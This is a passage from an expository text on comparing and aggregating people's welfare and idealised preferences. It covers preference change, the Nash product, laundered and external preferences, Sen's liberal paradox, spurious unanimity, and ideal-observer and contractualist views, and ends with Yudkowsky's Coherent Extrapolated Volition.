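In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows that a similar problem arises within a single life. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who cares deeply about art and wants to go on caring about it. Paul could go to business school, where he would gradually acquire a banker's tastes, and then do well in banking.

Voorhoeve uses a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how far each life would satisfy Paul's present extended preferences. Paul most prefers being a successful artist with an artist's tastes, which scores 1, and least prefers being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, which scores 0. He is indifferent between his present life and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. Being a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores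 0.3. But if Paul became that banker, he would consider it the best life and give it 1.

Bykvist recommends judging each life by the preferences Paul would have while leading it. On this method, going to business school raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1. But Paul the artist does not want to become someone who cares more about money than painting, and the method gives no weight to that. It would even imply that a studio that helped him keep his love of art is worth less to him than an introduction to banking that would destroy it.

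If we judge both lives by his present preferences, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But then we are judging his later life by values he has given up, as in the case of the philosopher in Sweden. This method even implies that turning the happy banker back into an artist would do him good.

Averaging the two sets of preferences over time does not avoid these problems. If Paul spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, the artist's preferences would still outweigh the banker's. Evening classes in art appreciation might then improve the banker's welfare even though he saw no point in them.

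Like Bykvist, Voorhoeve sets aside preferences formed under coercion or oppression. He also points out that a change of taste alone is not a problem. A woman who judges everything by how much pleasure it gives her may want fish for her birthday this year and steak the next. Her ranking of pleasures stays the same, so we can use it to compare the two dinners. Paul's case is different because he also changes his mind about which tastes are worth having.

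The first method compares the artist's 0.8 with the banker's 1, though the two numbers come from different scales, each running from 0 to 1. This is the method of equal ranges again, with Paul's earlier and later selves in place of Ann and Ben. So someone who says that we cannot compare different people's utilities may also be unable to say whether Paul was right to change careers. But if we had a good way to compare people, we could use it to compare the stages of Paul's life.

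Voorhoeve concludes that public policy should use a list of things that people with different values can all recognise as important, such as health, leisure, job satisfaction and the freedom to develop the tastes one wants to have. No measure of preference satisfaction fully respects both of Paul's views, so such a list may do as well as anything can, despite the common objection that it fails to respect each person's own view of her good. A government would still have to decide how much health is worth how much leisure, and the artist and the banker may disagree about that too.

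### Asking people which compromise is best

Perhaps we should ask people how to combine their interests. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether Americans prefer to add people's gains or multiply them. The multiplying rule chooses the option with the highest product of everyone's gains. It is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to analyse bargaining. Moore and colleagues call it contractualist because it is meant to resemble a deal that everyone could accept.

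Participants imagined that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals might shorten waiting times or journeys, add years of life, or cut the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the two leading proposals would reduce the cost of a visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
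| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the unequal proposal and the product favours the equal one. Participants had to say which of the three proposals was the best compromise. Some saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which the one with the largest product had the largest volume, some saw both and some saw neither. There were 102 participants in each condition, and each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed:

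| Proposal chosen | No chart | With one or both charts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest product | 54% | 67–76% |
| Highest sum | 17% | 11–18% |
| Neither | 29% | 12–16% |

The product won easily even among people who saw only the area chart, which should have helped the sum. It also did better than both a rule that favours the worst-off group and rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable. When the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, people who saw no chart picked it only 42 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

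Moore and colleagues chose cases in which the rules give different answers, and such cases can be rare. When every gain was 1, 51 or 101, the answers differed in 0.8 per cent of possible scenarios, but this rose to 17 per cent when the gains could be any whole number from 1 to 101. All participants were adults in the United States. The wording may also have affected their responses, since asking for the best "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something.

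The results are also compatible with adding. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying people's gains always gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. A participant might have thought that the first $51 off a medical bill does a family much more good than the next $50. If so, she could have chosen the equal proposal for the utilitarian reason that she thought it produced more total welfare.

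One advantage of the product is that it doesn't need a common unit for Ann's and Ben's gains, because doubling all of Ben's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the options the same. But we need to know where each person's gains start. Suppose one deal gives Ann 4 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. The products are 4 and 6, so the second deal wins. If we measure Ben's gains from a starting point 10 units lower, he gets 11 or 13, the products become 44 and 26, and the first deal wins. In bargaining, the natural starting point is what each person would have if the talks failed. This can favour people who are already well off, because they need a deal less.

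The experiment avoided this problem by giving every group's gains in the same units and from the same starting point. Participants did not have to decide how a banker's disappointment compares with an artist's, so even a unanimous result would not have shown how to compare them.

If everyone agreed, however, that the product was the best rule, their agreement might be evidence in its favour, particularly if they had thought carefully and had nothing to gain. But people can agree on a rule because they share a mistake, or because the rule suits them. For example, the citizens of a town might all approve of a rule that ignores the interests of people downstream. And if preferences make things good only by satisfying the people who have them, a preference about rules seems to be one more preference to include in the total, and we would still need a rule for including it.

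The participants did not all agree, so we can say that they preferred the product only by counting heads. That gives a person with a mild preference for multiplying as much influence as one who is sure that multiplying is unjust. Someone who believed in adding could object that we should have added up the strengths of the participants' preferences instead. A council might still use the product because most residents want it to, but, as with the skating rink, that would not show that the chosen option is better for them.

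## Which preferences count in the social total

A government that has chosen a rule for combining people's gains still has to decide whether every satisfied preference counts as a gain. A sadist's desire to hurt someone can meet the usual conditions on idealised preferences, and would then count towards the total. He may be fully informed and want to hurt his victim because he knows what the victim feels. His preferences may also be coherent, and they need not be adaptive.

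*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who find it disagreeable just to know that a small minority lives among them. Suppose that driving out one family would lower its members' utility by a total of 1,000 units and raise that of each prejudiced neighbour by 1. With 1,001 such neighbours, driving the family out produces the larger total. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic because no real bigots have such intense desires. Chang answers that nobody's desire has to be intense if there are enough bigots. Prejudice could also change the outcome of ordinary decisions, such as whether to admit a few more immigrants.

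### Laundering preferences

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total. In a passage Chang quotes, he argues that a utilitarian's obligation to help others comes from general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, so his wish for food or medicine counts as much as anyone's.

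Robert Goodin calls this sort of exclusion "laundering preferences". Critics of utilitarianism often respond to cruel preferences by giving the victims rights that hold regardless of the total. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) thinks this retreat from utility to rights is premature. The retreat seems necessary only because theorists usually treat a preference as a bare ranking, which does not distinguish between what a starving man gains from a meal and what he gains from indulging his sadism. If we look at what lies behind the ranking, we can remove the objectionable preferences and add up the rest. Chang reports that Goodin bases the justification on the adding up itself, since the decision to respect everyone's preferences has implications for which preferences can go into the sum.

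One objection is that the filter relies on a moral standard that preferences were supposed to provide. A preference theorist cannot dismiss a man's wish to count blades of grass as worthless, and dismissing the sadist's wish as wicked looks similar. But excluding the sadist's wish need not be a judgement about his well-being. A theorist can accept that torturing someone would be good for the sadist, because he wants it, and deny that this gives anyone else a reason to allow it. This preserves the preference theory of well-being, but it makes the theory of what is right depend on something besides preferences, which in Harsanyi's case is goodwill.

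That dependence fits badly with Harsanyi's argument from the impartial observer. The observer might turn out to be the sadist, so she has a reason to count his pleasure as well as his victim's pain. Chang observes that laundering abandons the point of utilitarianism if the point is to choose as a self-interested person would if she didn't know who she was. If the point is to show equal concern for everyone, laundering is a way to do so. A sadist could still ask why he should care about equal concern, and he may find no reason to in his own preferences.

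Harsanyi's list also needs interpretation. A woman who resents the man who robbed her may want him to go to prison. Whether this is ill will or a desire for justice depends on what robbers deserve, and we cannot learn that by examining her preferences.

### Preferences about other people's shares

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sorted preferences by subject matter instead of motive. A personal preference is about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, whereas an external preference is about how other people get them. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

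Suppose a council has one flat to let. Farah and Graham both want it, and Farah would gain more from it. Two other residents, who do not want the flat and will never meet either of them, dislike Farah's religion and would each gain 2 if Graham got the flat.

| | Flat goes to Farah | Flat goes to Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Farah's gain | 10 | 0 |
| Graham's gain | 0 | 7 |
| Total of personal preferences | 10 | 7 |
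| The two residents' gains | 0 | 4 |
| Total of all preferences | 10 | 11 |

If we count only personal preferences, Farah gets the flat. Adding the residents' external preferences gives it to Graham.

Dworkin described this as a form of double counting. He thought it corrupted the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive, because Farah's chances now depend on how much other people respect her as well as on who else needs a flat. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the residents' wishes would be undercounting, and so would fail to treat the residents as equals. The table does include each number only once. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because it persuades only people who already believe that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

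Dworkin's better argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences matter equally, so they think the view behind this preference is false. Dworkin concluded that they would be inconsistent if they counted it in the same way as an ordinary preference, such as a wish for a larger garden.

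Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. Someone can think a theory false and still count its followers' desire to see it put into practice, much as the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count people's taste for fairness while rejecting fairness as a principle. But a utilitarian who did this would sometimes have to make people worse off in their own lives to carry out theories she considered baseless, simply because they were popular. That seems a good reason to ignore the Nazi's preference, even if counting it would not be illogical. That reason does not obviously apply to someone who has no theory and just dislikes Farah.

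### Whether benevolent preferences must go too

Suppose the two residents have nothing against Farah but are fond of Graham, who once coached their sons at football. If each would gain 2 from seeing him get the flat, the table stays the same, and Farah loses the flat because she is less popular. If it was unfair for the residents' dislike to decide who got the flat, it seems just as unfair for their affection to decide it. Dworkin excluded benevolent external preferences for this reason. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their families and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

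Benevolence changes the result only if people care about some more than others. Suppose three people each care about every other person's gain half as much as their own. Each person's gain then counts once through her own preferences and half through each of the other two people's, which makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. All the totals double, so the ranking is the same whether this benevolence is included or excluded. Chang's argument is directed at altruism that favours some people over others, which is the kind that can result in Farah losing the flat.

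Ignoring a mother's wish for her child to recover may seem harsh. A theorist could reply that the mother's sleepless nights and grief happen to her, so they count as personal. But the bigoted residents might also lose sleep over Farah's moving in, and their distress would be just as real. Chang notes that Dworkin did not say what counts as a good. If satisfying an external preference were itself a good for the person who has it, every external preference would also be personal. So the theorist needs some reason other than the distinction between personal and external preferences to count the mother's grief and ignore the residents' distress.

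Dworkin would exclude even some preferences about a person's own life, such as an ascetic's wish to consume little so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would see the ascetic's habits as a distortion to correct, and would have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang would instead count moral convictions only insofar as they concern how the person holding them wants to live. If someone has moral reasons for not wanting to encounter pornography, her preference would count against displaying it in the street but not against her neighbour's reading it at home.

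### Leaving each person's affairs to that person

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reaches a similar result without classifying any motive as bad. In the model, a social outcome is a list that specifies an outcome for each person. As in Harsanyi's theorem, everyone's preferences among lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, and so do society's. Mori adds two conditions:

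- **Mutual independence.** A person may care about what happens to her and about what happens to others, but not about how the two are correlated. If two lotteries give her the same chances, and give the others the same chances, she is indifferent between them.
- **Individual sovereignty.** If two lotteries differ only in one person's chances, society ranks them as that person does.

Mutual independence lets us split each person's utility into a self-regarding part, which depends on her own outcome, and an other-regarding part. Whenever sovereignty applies to her, the other-regarding part is the same for both lotteries, so society follows only the self-regarding part. Society must also share her indifference to correlations, so its utility is a sum with a separate term for each person. Mori proves that the two conditions make society's utility a sum of people's self-regarding utilities with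 positive weights. People's wishes about one another can influence these weights but are not included in the sum.

In the case of the flat, society could not add the residents' 4 to Graham's total, whether the 4 came from prejudice or affection. But prejudice might still lower the weight society gives Farah's gain. Mori also characterises a method that derives the weights from how much people care about one another, and acknowledges that a society using it would take on their prejudices.

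This method can also conflict with the Pareto principle. Mori gives an example with three people, whom we can call Helen, Ivan and Jo. Each row of the table shows how much weight someone gives to each person's self-regarding gain. Society's weight for each person is the geometric mean of the three numbers above it:

| | Helen's gain | Ivan's gain | Jo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
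| Ivan | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Jo | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose a plan would leave Helen 11 worse off and Ivan and Jo each 10 better off. Helen values it at −11 + 10 + 10 = 9, so she wants to make the sacrifice. Ivan and Jo each value it at −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25. All three want the plan, but society values it at −11 + 5 + 5 = −1 and rejects it. Mori accepts that society will sometimes overrule everyone in this way, and points out that readers who think other-regarding preferences should count for more can treat the theorem as an argument against sovereignty.

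Mutual independence also excludes some common preferences. A man who wants a pay rise only if his colleague does not get one cares about how their outcomes are correlated, so the theorem does not cover such envy. Sovereignty has little force when one person's outcome cannot change without changing someone else's. If the council has to give the flat to either Farah or Graham, no choice affects only one of them, so sovereignty never applies. The theorem holds again if the council may also leave the flat empty.

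### Prude, Lewd and one book

In 1970, Sen showed that even a very limited respect for private choices can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. As Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, describes them, Prude would like to be the one to read the book if anyone has to, while Lewd would like to read it but would maliciously enjoy forcing it on Prude even more. Their rankings are:

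| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them has the right to decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. We can then derive society's ranking as follows:

1. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. This is his own business, so society ranks nobody's reading it above Prude's reading it.
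2. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it. This is her own business, so society ranks Lewd's reading it above nobody's reading it.
3. Both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, society ranks Prude's reading it above Lewd's reading it.

Society therefore prefers Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. Whichever outcome it chooses, it ranks another higher. Giving Prude and Lewd more information may not help, because they may both already know exactly what is in the book and how the other would react to it.

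Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. Another response is to launder the preferences by ignoring Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book and Lewd's wish that Prude read it. That leaves Prude's wish not to read it and Lewd's wish to read it. Lewd's reading the book satisfies both, and it also ranks first on Mori's weighted sum, whatever the weights. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so laundering reverses a preference they share.

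Chang would keep the Pareto principle and let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But once Prude had the book, he would still rather put it down. Someone would have to check that he was reading it, and that would be an unusual role for a liberal state.

Mill held that someone may do as she likes if she does not damage other people's interests, and that their mere disapproval does not count as damage. According to Green, Mill extended this to groups that act unanimously. Mill's principle therefore permits Lewd to pick up the book, Lewd and Prude to agree that Prude will read it instead, and Prude to put it down, which returns them to where they started. The principle can permit this cycle without contradiction because it governs what people may do and does not rank the outcomes. Green proves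 that under certain conditions Mill's principle permits only the changes that the Pareto principle recommends. One condition is that nobody opposes a change that the others want and that does not damage his own interests. Prude violates this condition when he objects to Lewd's reading the book.

### Two duellists

Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book, but he wants to keep it from her and she wants to annoy him. In other cases, people agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a duel that both men want to fight because each is confident of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to either man, losing costs him 20, and each gives himself an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so both prefer to fight, and by the Pareto principle society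 should prefer it too.

Their beliefs cannot both be right. If the first man's chance of winning is *p*, the second man's is 1 − *p*, and their expectations are:

- First man: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Second man: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

These add up to −10 whatever *p* is, because one man will gain 10 and the other will lose 20. The duel is therefore certain to produce a net loss. The duel looked like a gain of 8 only because the two men used different probabilities.

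The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on a preference without agreement on the reasons for it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he argues that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to prefer anything, so she has to look at the reasons behind it. When people's reasons conflict, she cannot accept them all, and their agreement does not commit her to the preference they share. He does not think this undermines the democratic principle that a government may carry out what its citizens unanimously decide.

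Mongin had also proved that spurious unanimity creates a formal problem when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If society satisfies expected utility theory and follows every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions it must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single person. Harsanyi avoids this by assuming that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues avoid it by applying the Pareto principle only to choices that involve probabilities everyone accepts. Society's utilities and probabilities are then weighted combinations of those of its members.

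### When correcting beliefs is enough

Idealising the duellists would remove their spurious agreement if it gave them the same accurate estimate of their chances. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects −5 and neither wants to fight. If the first man has an 80 per cent chance, he still expects 4, but the second now expects −14 and will refuse. Whatever the accurate estimate is, they won't both want to fight, because a man gains on average only if his chance of winning is above two-thirds, and that cannot be true of both.

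Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this into a test. They would count unanimity in favour of an option only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference for it. The duel fails this test, but an exchange of apples for pears can pass because it depends on different tastes, which they hold cannot be wrong.

An agreement can pass this test and still depend on a mistake. Mongin imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Suppose the traditionalists would gain 2 if their way of life survived and lose 10 if it disappeared. They put the chance of its disappearing at 10 per cent, so they expect a net gain of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.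 The modernisers would gain 10 if it disappeared and nothing if it survived. They put the chance of its disappearing at 90 per cent, so they expect a gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The bridge passes the test because both groups would support it if they all believed the chance was 10 per cent. But if the real chance is 50 per cent, the traditionalists' expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. Correcting their beliefs would turn the agreement into a conflict. This would be a partial improvement, because the decision would no longer depend on the traditionalists' mistake, but society would have to weigh their loss against the modernisers' gain, which brings back the problem of comparing gains and losses between people.

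Mongin thinks that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose everyone knows that a new bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the end of the old ways and regret the comfort, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets, so everyone favours the bridge. Since nobody holds a false belief, correcting beliefs cannot solve the problem.

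It is less clear that anything needs correcting. If preferences are only evidence of what is good, the conflict is troubling, because the two groups disagree about which effect is the good one. But if preferences make things good for people, the bridge benefits both groups, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Two friends can be right to choose the same restaurant when one goes for the food and puts up with the music, and the other does the reverse.

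Even when the disagreement is factual, it matters how we correct it. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 90 black and 10 white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (none or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, averaging their answers gives 10 per cent, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

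The duellists might be in a similar position if each knew something about the pistols that the other did not. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for versions of the Pareto principle that apply only when people agree about the probabilities. Such a principle can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they privately knew. Averaging their beliefs would not help. People need to share their evidence before anyone combines their preferences, which is one reason to consider idealising the members of a group together rather than one at a time.

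## The hypothetical preferences of a whole society

The two people who drew balls from the urn could only have reached the right answer together. Some philosophers have likewise tried to describe a standpoint for a whole society. They build a way of settling conflicts into the standpoint, instead of working out each member's preferences and then looking for a rule to combine them.

### The citizen and the judge

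Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguished the general will from the will of all. The will of all is the sum of what citizens want for themselves, whereas the general will aims at their common interest. One person can have both sorts of will. A shopkeeper whose customers come by car may want the town to keep a road open, but also recognise that closing it would be better for the town as a whole. Rousseau thought that citizens voting on a law should say whether it agrees with the general will, not whether it suits them. On his view, someone who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will.

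On this view, a vote is evidence about the common interest, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows how good that evidence could be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each citizen independently has a 51 per cent chance of choosing it. The majority of 1,001 citizens will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But this assumes that there is a right answer before anyone votes. Amir might sincerely judge that the town's interest lies in wildlife, Beth in water and Carl in homes. If nothing determines which of these matters most, the losers have made no mistake, and it is hard to defend Rousseau's claim that a person whom others compel to obey the general will is "forced to be free".

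In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed a theory that relies on one judge instead of the citizens. On this theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all at once. He has no personal interest in the outcome and no special feeling for or against anyone. He is consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would have made the definition circular.

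The observer reacts to the whole situation rather than adding up preferences or votes, so he could approve of a reservoir that every citizen opposed. Harsanyi's impartial observer has more reason to care what the citizens want, because she imagines that she might turn out to be any of them. Two people could also meet all of Firth's conditions and react differently. If one were cautious and the other bold, they might disagree about whether the town should risk a drought to save a rare bird. If an act is right only when every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only when every one would disapprove, an act that divided them would be neither right nor wrong.

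### Railton's social point of view

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with everyone's interests instead of one judge's reactions. He defines what is morally right as what we would rationally approve if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He means the objective interests that his theory of a person's good identifies, so his account of rightness idealises each person first and then adds up their interests. Acts can be more or less right, depending on how closely they approach this standard.

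To compare two people's interests without assuming that all interests come down to one thing, such as happiness, Railton asks whether it would matter more to someone to be the first person and have one interest satisfied, or to be the second and have the other satisfied. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and stable answers, which he acknowledges is a large assumption. The two observers who disagreed about whether Ann or Ben had more at stake could both have been fully informed. Railton points out that people make a similar, though somewhat weaker, comparison when they choose between courses of action that would change their own desires. But the case of Paul, the artist who might become a banker, suggests that those comparisons are also in doubt.

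The theory does not imply that everyone has a reason to do what is right. Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it pays. The knave can agree that his conduct is unjust, understand exactly what that means, and still ask why it should matter to him. Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to change, because what is rational from a social point of view need not be rational for each member of the society.

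Railton also suggests how real societies might move towards his standard. If a social arrangement neglects a group's interests, members of the group may become discontented, even before anyone thinks the arrangement is unjust. They may then press for more weight in decisions, as people did in rebellions against feudal estates and in campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. Railton grants that repression or socialisation can prevent this, and that other forces push societies away from the standard.

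This account explains some moral progress, but how much unrest a group causes depends on its power as well as on how badly it is neglected. A large group of dockers can close a port, while a few scattered servants with equally strong interests can do very little. People not yet born cannot protest at all. So even if a society responded to every protest, its norms might move towards the interests of those best able to organise.

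### Rawls and agreements that nobody made

Full information can sharpen conflicts. A landlord who knows exactly how much a rent limit would cost him has more reason to oppose it than one who is unsure. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls therefore took information away. He imagined people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions from what he called the original position. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or aims in life, so a landlord among them could not tailor the principles to his own interests.

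Since the people in the original position do not know what they will want, they cannot compare societies by how well each would satisfy their preferences. Rawls has them consider what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Suppose that half of a society are workers and half are owners, and that these numbers measure their shares:

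| | Workers | Owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Second society | 40 | 50 | 45 |

Someone who assumed an equal chance of being a worker or an owner and wanted the highest average would choose the first society. Rawls's people refuse to rely on such probabilities and want to protect themselves against the worst outcome, so they choose the second, provided basic liberties are equally secure in both.

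The parties in Rawls's original position agree unanimously without bargaining, because they all have the same information and reason in the same way. Rawls observes that we could consider the choice of any one of them, so the original position is closer to an imagined judge than to a negotiation. The differences between citizens' lives, such as Nora's love of music and Carl's concern about homes, have no influence on the principles, though the principles will protect their freedom to pursue these interests. Rawls chose what to conceal from the parties in order to make the agreement fair, so the result depends on a moral judgement as well as on what people would prefer.

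Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know it was valuable, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody could fairly demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday, because only an actual agreement can bind someone after it becomes inconvenient.

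Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement might draw attention to a reason. In his example, some poker players discover during a hand that the pack is a card short. One player expects to win and refuses to start again. The others may tell him that he would have agreed to a fresh deal if they had discussed the possibility before the game. They mean that a fresh deal is so clearly fair that only someone with a stake in the present hand would refuse it, not that he made a promise.

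This reply preserves many uses of idealised preferences. A woman who would not want to marry her sweetheart if she knew more has not committed to staying single, but she may still learn something about the marriage from her informed preference. The reply gives less support to coercion. If the town floods Carl's land for the reservoir, it cannot say that he consented because an idealised Carl would have. It would have to give him the idealised Carl's reasons, and he might reject them.

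### Whether rational people would agree

If idealising a society's members made them want the same things, the society would need no method of settling conflicts. Michael Smith argues that idealising people would make them agree in this way. When people disagree about what there is reason to do, they argue as though at least one of them must be wrong. Smith takes this to show that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. Since he defines reasons by what people would want if they were fully rational, all fully rational people would have to want the same things to happen in those circumstances. He accepts that if they would want different things, there are no such reasons. As evidence that they might agree, he points to moral agreement already reached through argument, for example about slavery.

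Sobel and other philosophers doubt that this is enough to expect convergence. Smith's rational person makes her desires more coherent, but the desires she ends up with may depend on those she started with. If one person cares mainly about achievement and another about comfort, each could become more devoted to that aim by giving up desires that do not fit with it. Even Nora alone could make her desires coherent in two ways. Smith could call one result unreasonable however coherent it is, but he would then need a standard other than coherence.

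The history of slavery is not decisive either. Many people turned against slavery because they heard what it was like for the slaves, as we would expect if Smith is right. But they also influenced one another's feelings, and in the United States the slaveholders lost a war. We would have better evidence of convergence if people with very different starting values and no contact with one another reached the same conclusions.

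Railton's account does not require convergence. A. J. Ayer argued that value judgements cannot be true or false in the way factual ones are, because people with different ultimate values could keep them whatever the evidence. Railton replies that what it is rational for someone to believe also depends partly on that person's ends, so a rational person could also reject science despite argument and evidence. If that does not cast doubt on the facts of chemistry, a similar lack of agreement about values need not cast doubt on moral facts.

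That may rescue moral facts, but it doesn't give a society a shared preference. A more limited convergence might be enough to give it one. People could agree that they don't want anyone to poison a reservoir and still disagree about whether to build one.

### Ann, Ben and the order of steps

Whether people agree can also depend on whether we idealise them separately or together. Suppose Ann and Ben are old friends, both about to move. If we inform each of them only about the places they could live, Ann would choose the city and Ben would choose the coast. If we also inform them about each other, and about what their friendship would mean to them in later life, both would care most about living in the same place. Their utilities, measured in a common unit, would be:

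| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the city | 4 | 3 |
| Both on the coast | 3 | 4 |
| Ann in the city, Ben on the coast | 1 | 1 |
| Ann on the coast, Ben in the city | 0 | 0 |

If we idealise Ann and Ben separately, Ann prefers the city and Ben prefers the coast. Sending each to their preferred place would respect both preferences but give each of them only 1, when either shared home would give both of them at least 3. No rule for combining the two separate answers can correct this, because neither answer includes the information that they would want to live together.

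If we idealise them together, there are two stable outcomes. Once both live in the city, neither would gain by moving alone, and the same is true on the coast. The totals are equal (4 + 3 = 7) and so are the products (4 × 3 = 12), so neither adding nor multiplying favours one place. We could imagine them talking it over, but the result might depend on who spoke first. A coin toss would be fair, but it would not reveal a preference they already had. Idealising them together establishes only that they should live in the same place.

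Idealising people together can also carry their existing relationships into the result. If Ann had learned since childhood to give way to others, an imagined conversation might end with both of them on the coast every time. We would have to decide whether to correct her deference before the conversation, which again requires a view about which influences are good.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

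The most ambitious proposal for idealising people together is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It suggested that an AI far more capable than people should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. Yudkowsky did not trust programmers, including himself, to write down the right moral principles for the AI to follow.

His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his volition is for box B. To extrapolate humanity's volition, the AI would predict what people would want if they met four conditions:

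- They knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. If he did, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so it is not part of his volition.
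- They had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

The third condition uses Fred's own standards to remove his murderous desire, whereas Harsanyi excluded malice by appealing to goodwill. The condition would not remove the desire if Fred were content to hate people. The fourth condition makes the idealisation joint, so it would take into account that Ann and Ben want to live in the same place.

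Yudkowsky also wanted people's wishes to govern the extrapolation itself. Before asking what Fred's volition favours, the AI would ask which of his desires Fred wants it to include. It might discover that people want it to use a different method, or to stop. This looks circular, as did Ruth's choice of how to correct her own preferences. Yudkowsky's answer is to proceed in rounds. We first ask what someone would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, extrapolate her towards that, and then ask again. We can't start by asking what she would mean by it if she were wiser, because we don't yet know what "wiser" means.

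Working in rounds avoids the circularity but does not guarantee a unique answer. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, but he does not mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. Someone choosing a practical plan could accept that. It is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks the result defines what is good, because "somewhere good to live" then has to mean something apart from the result.

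### What happens when wishes conflict

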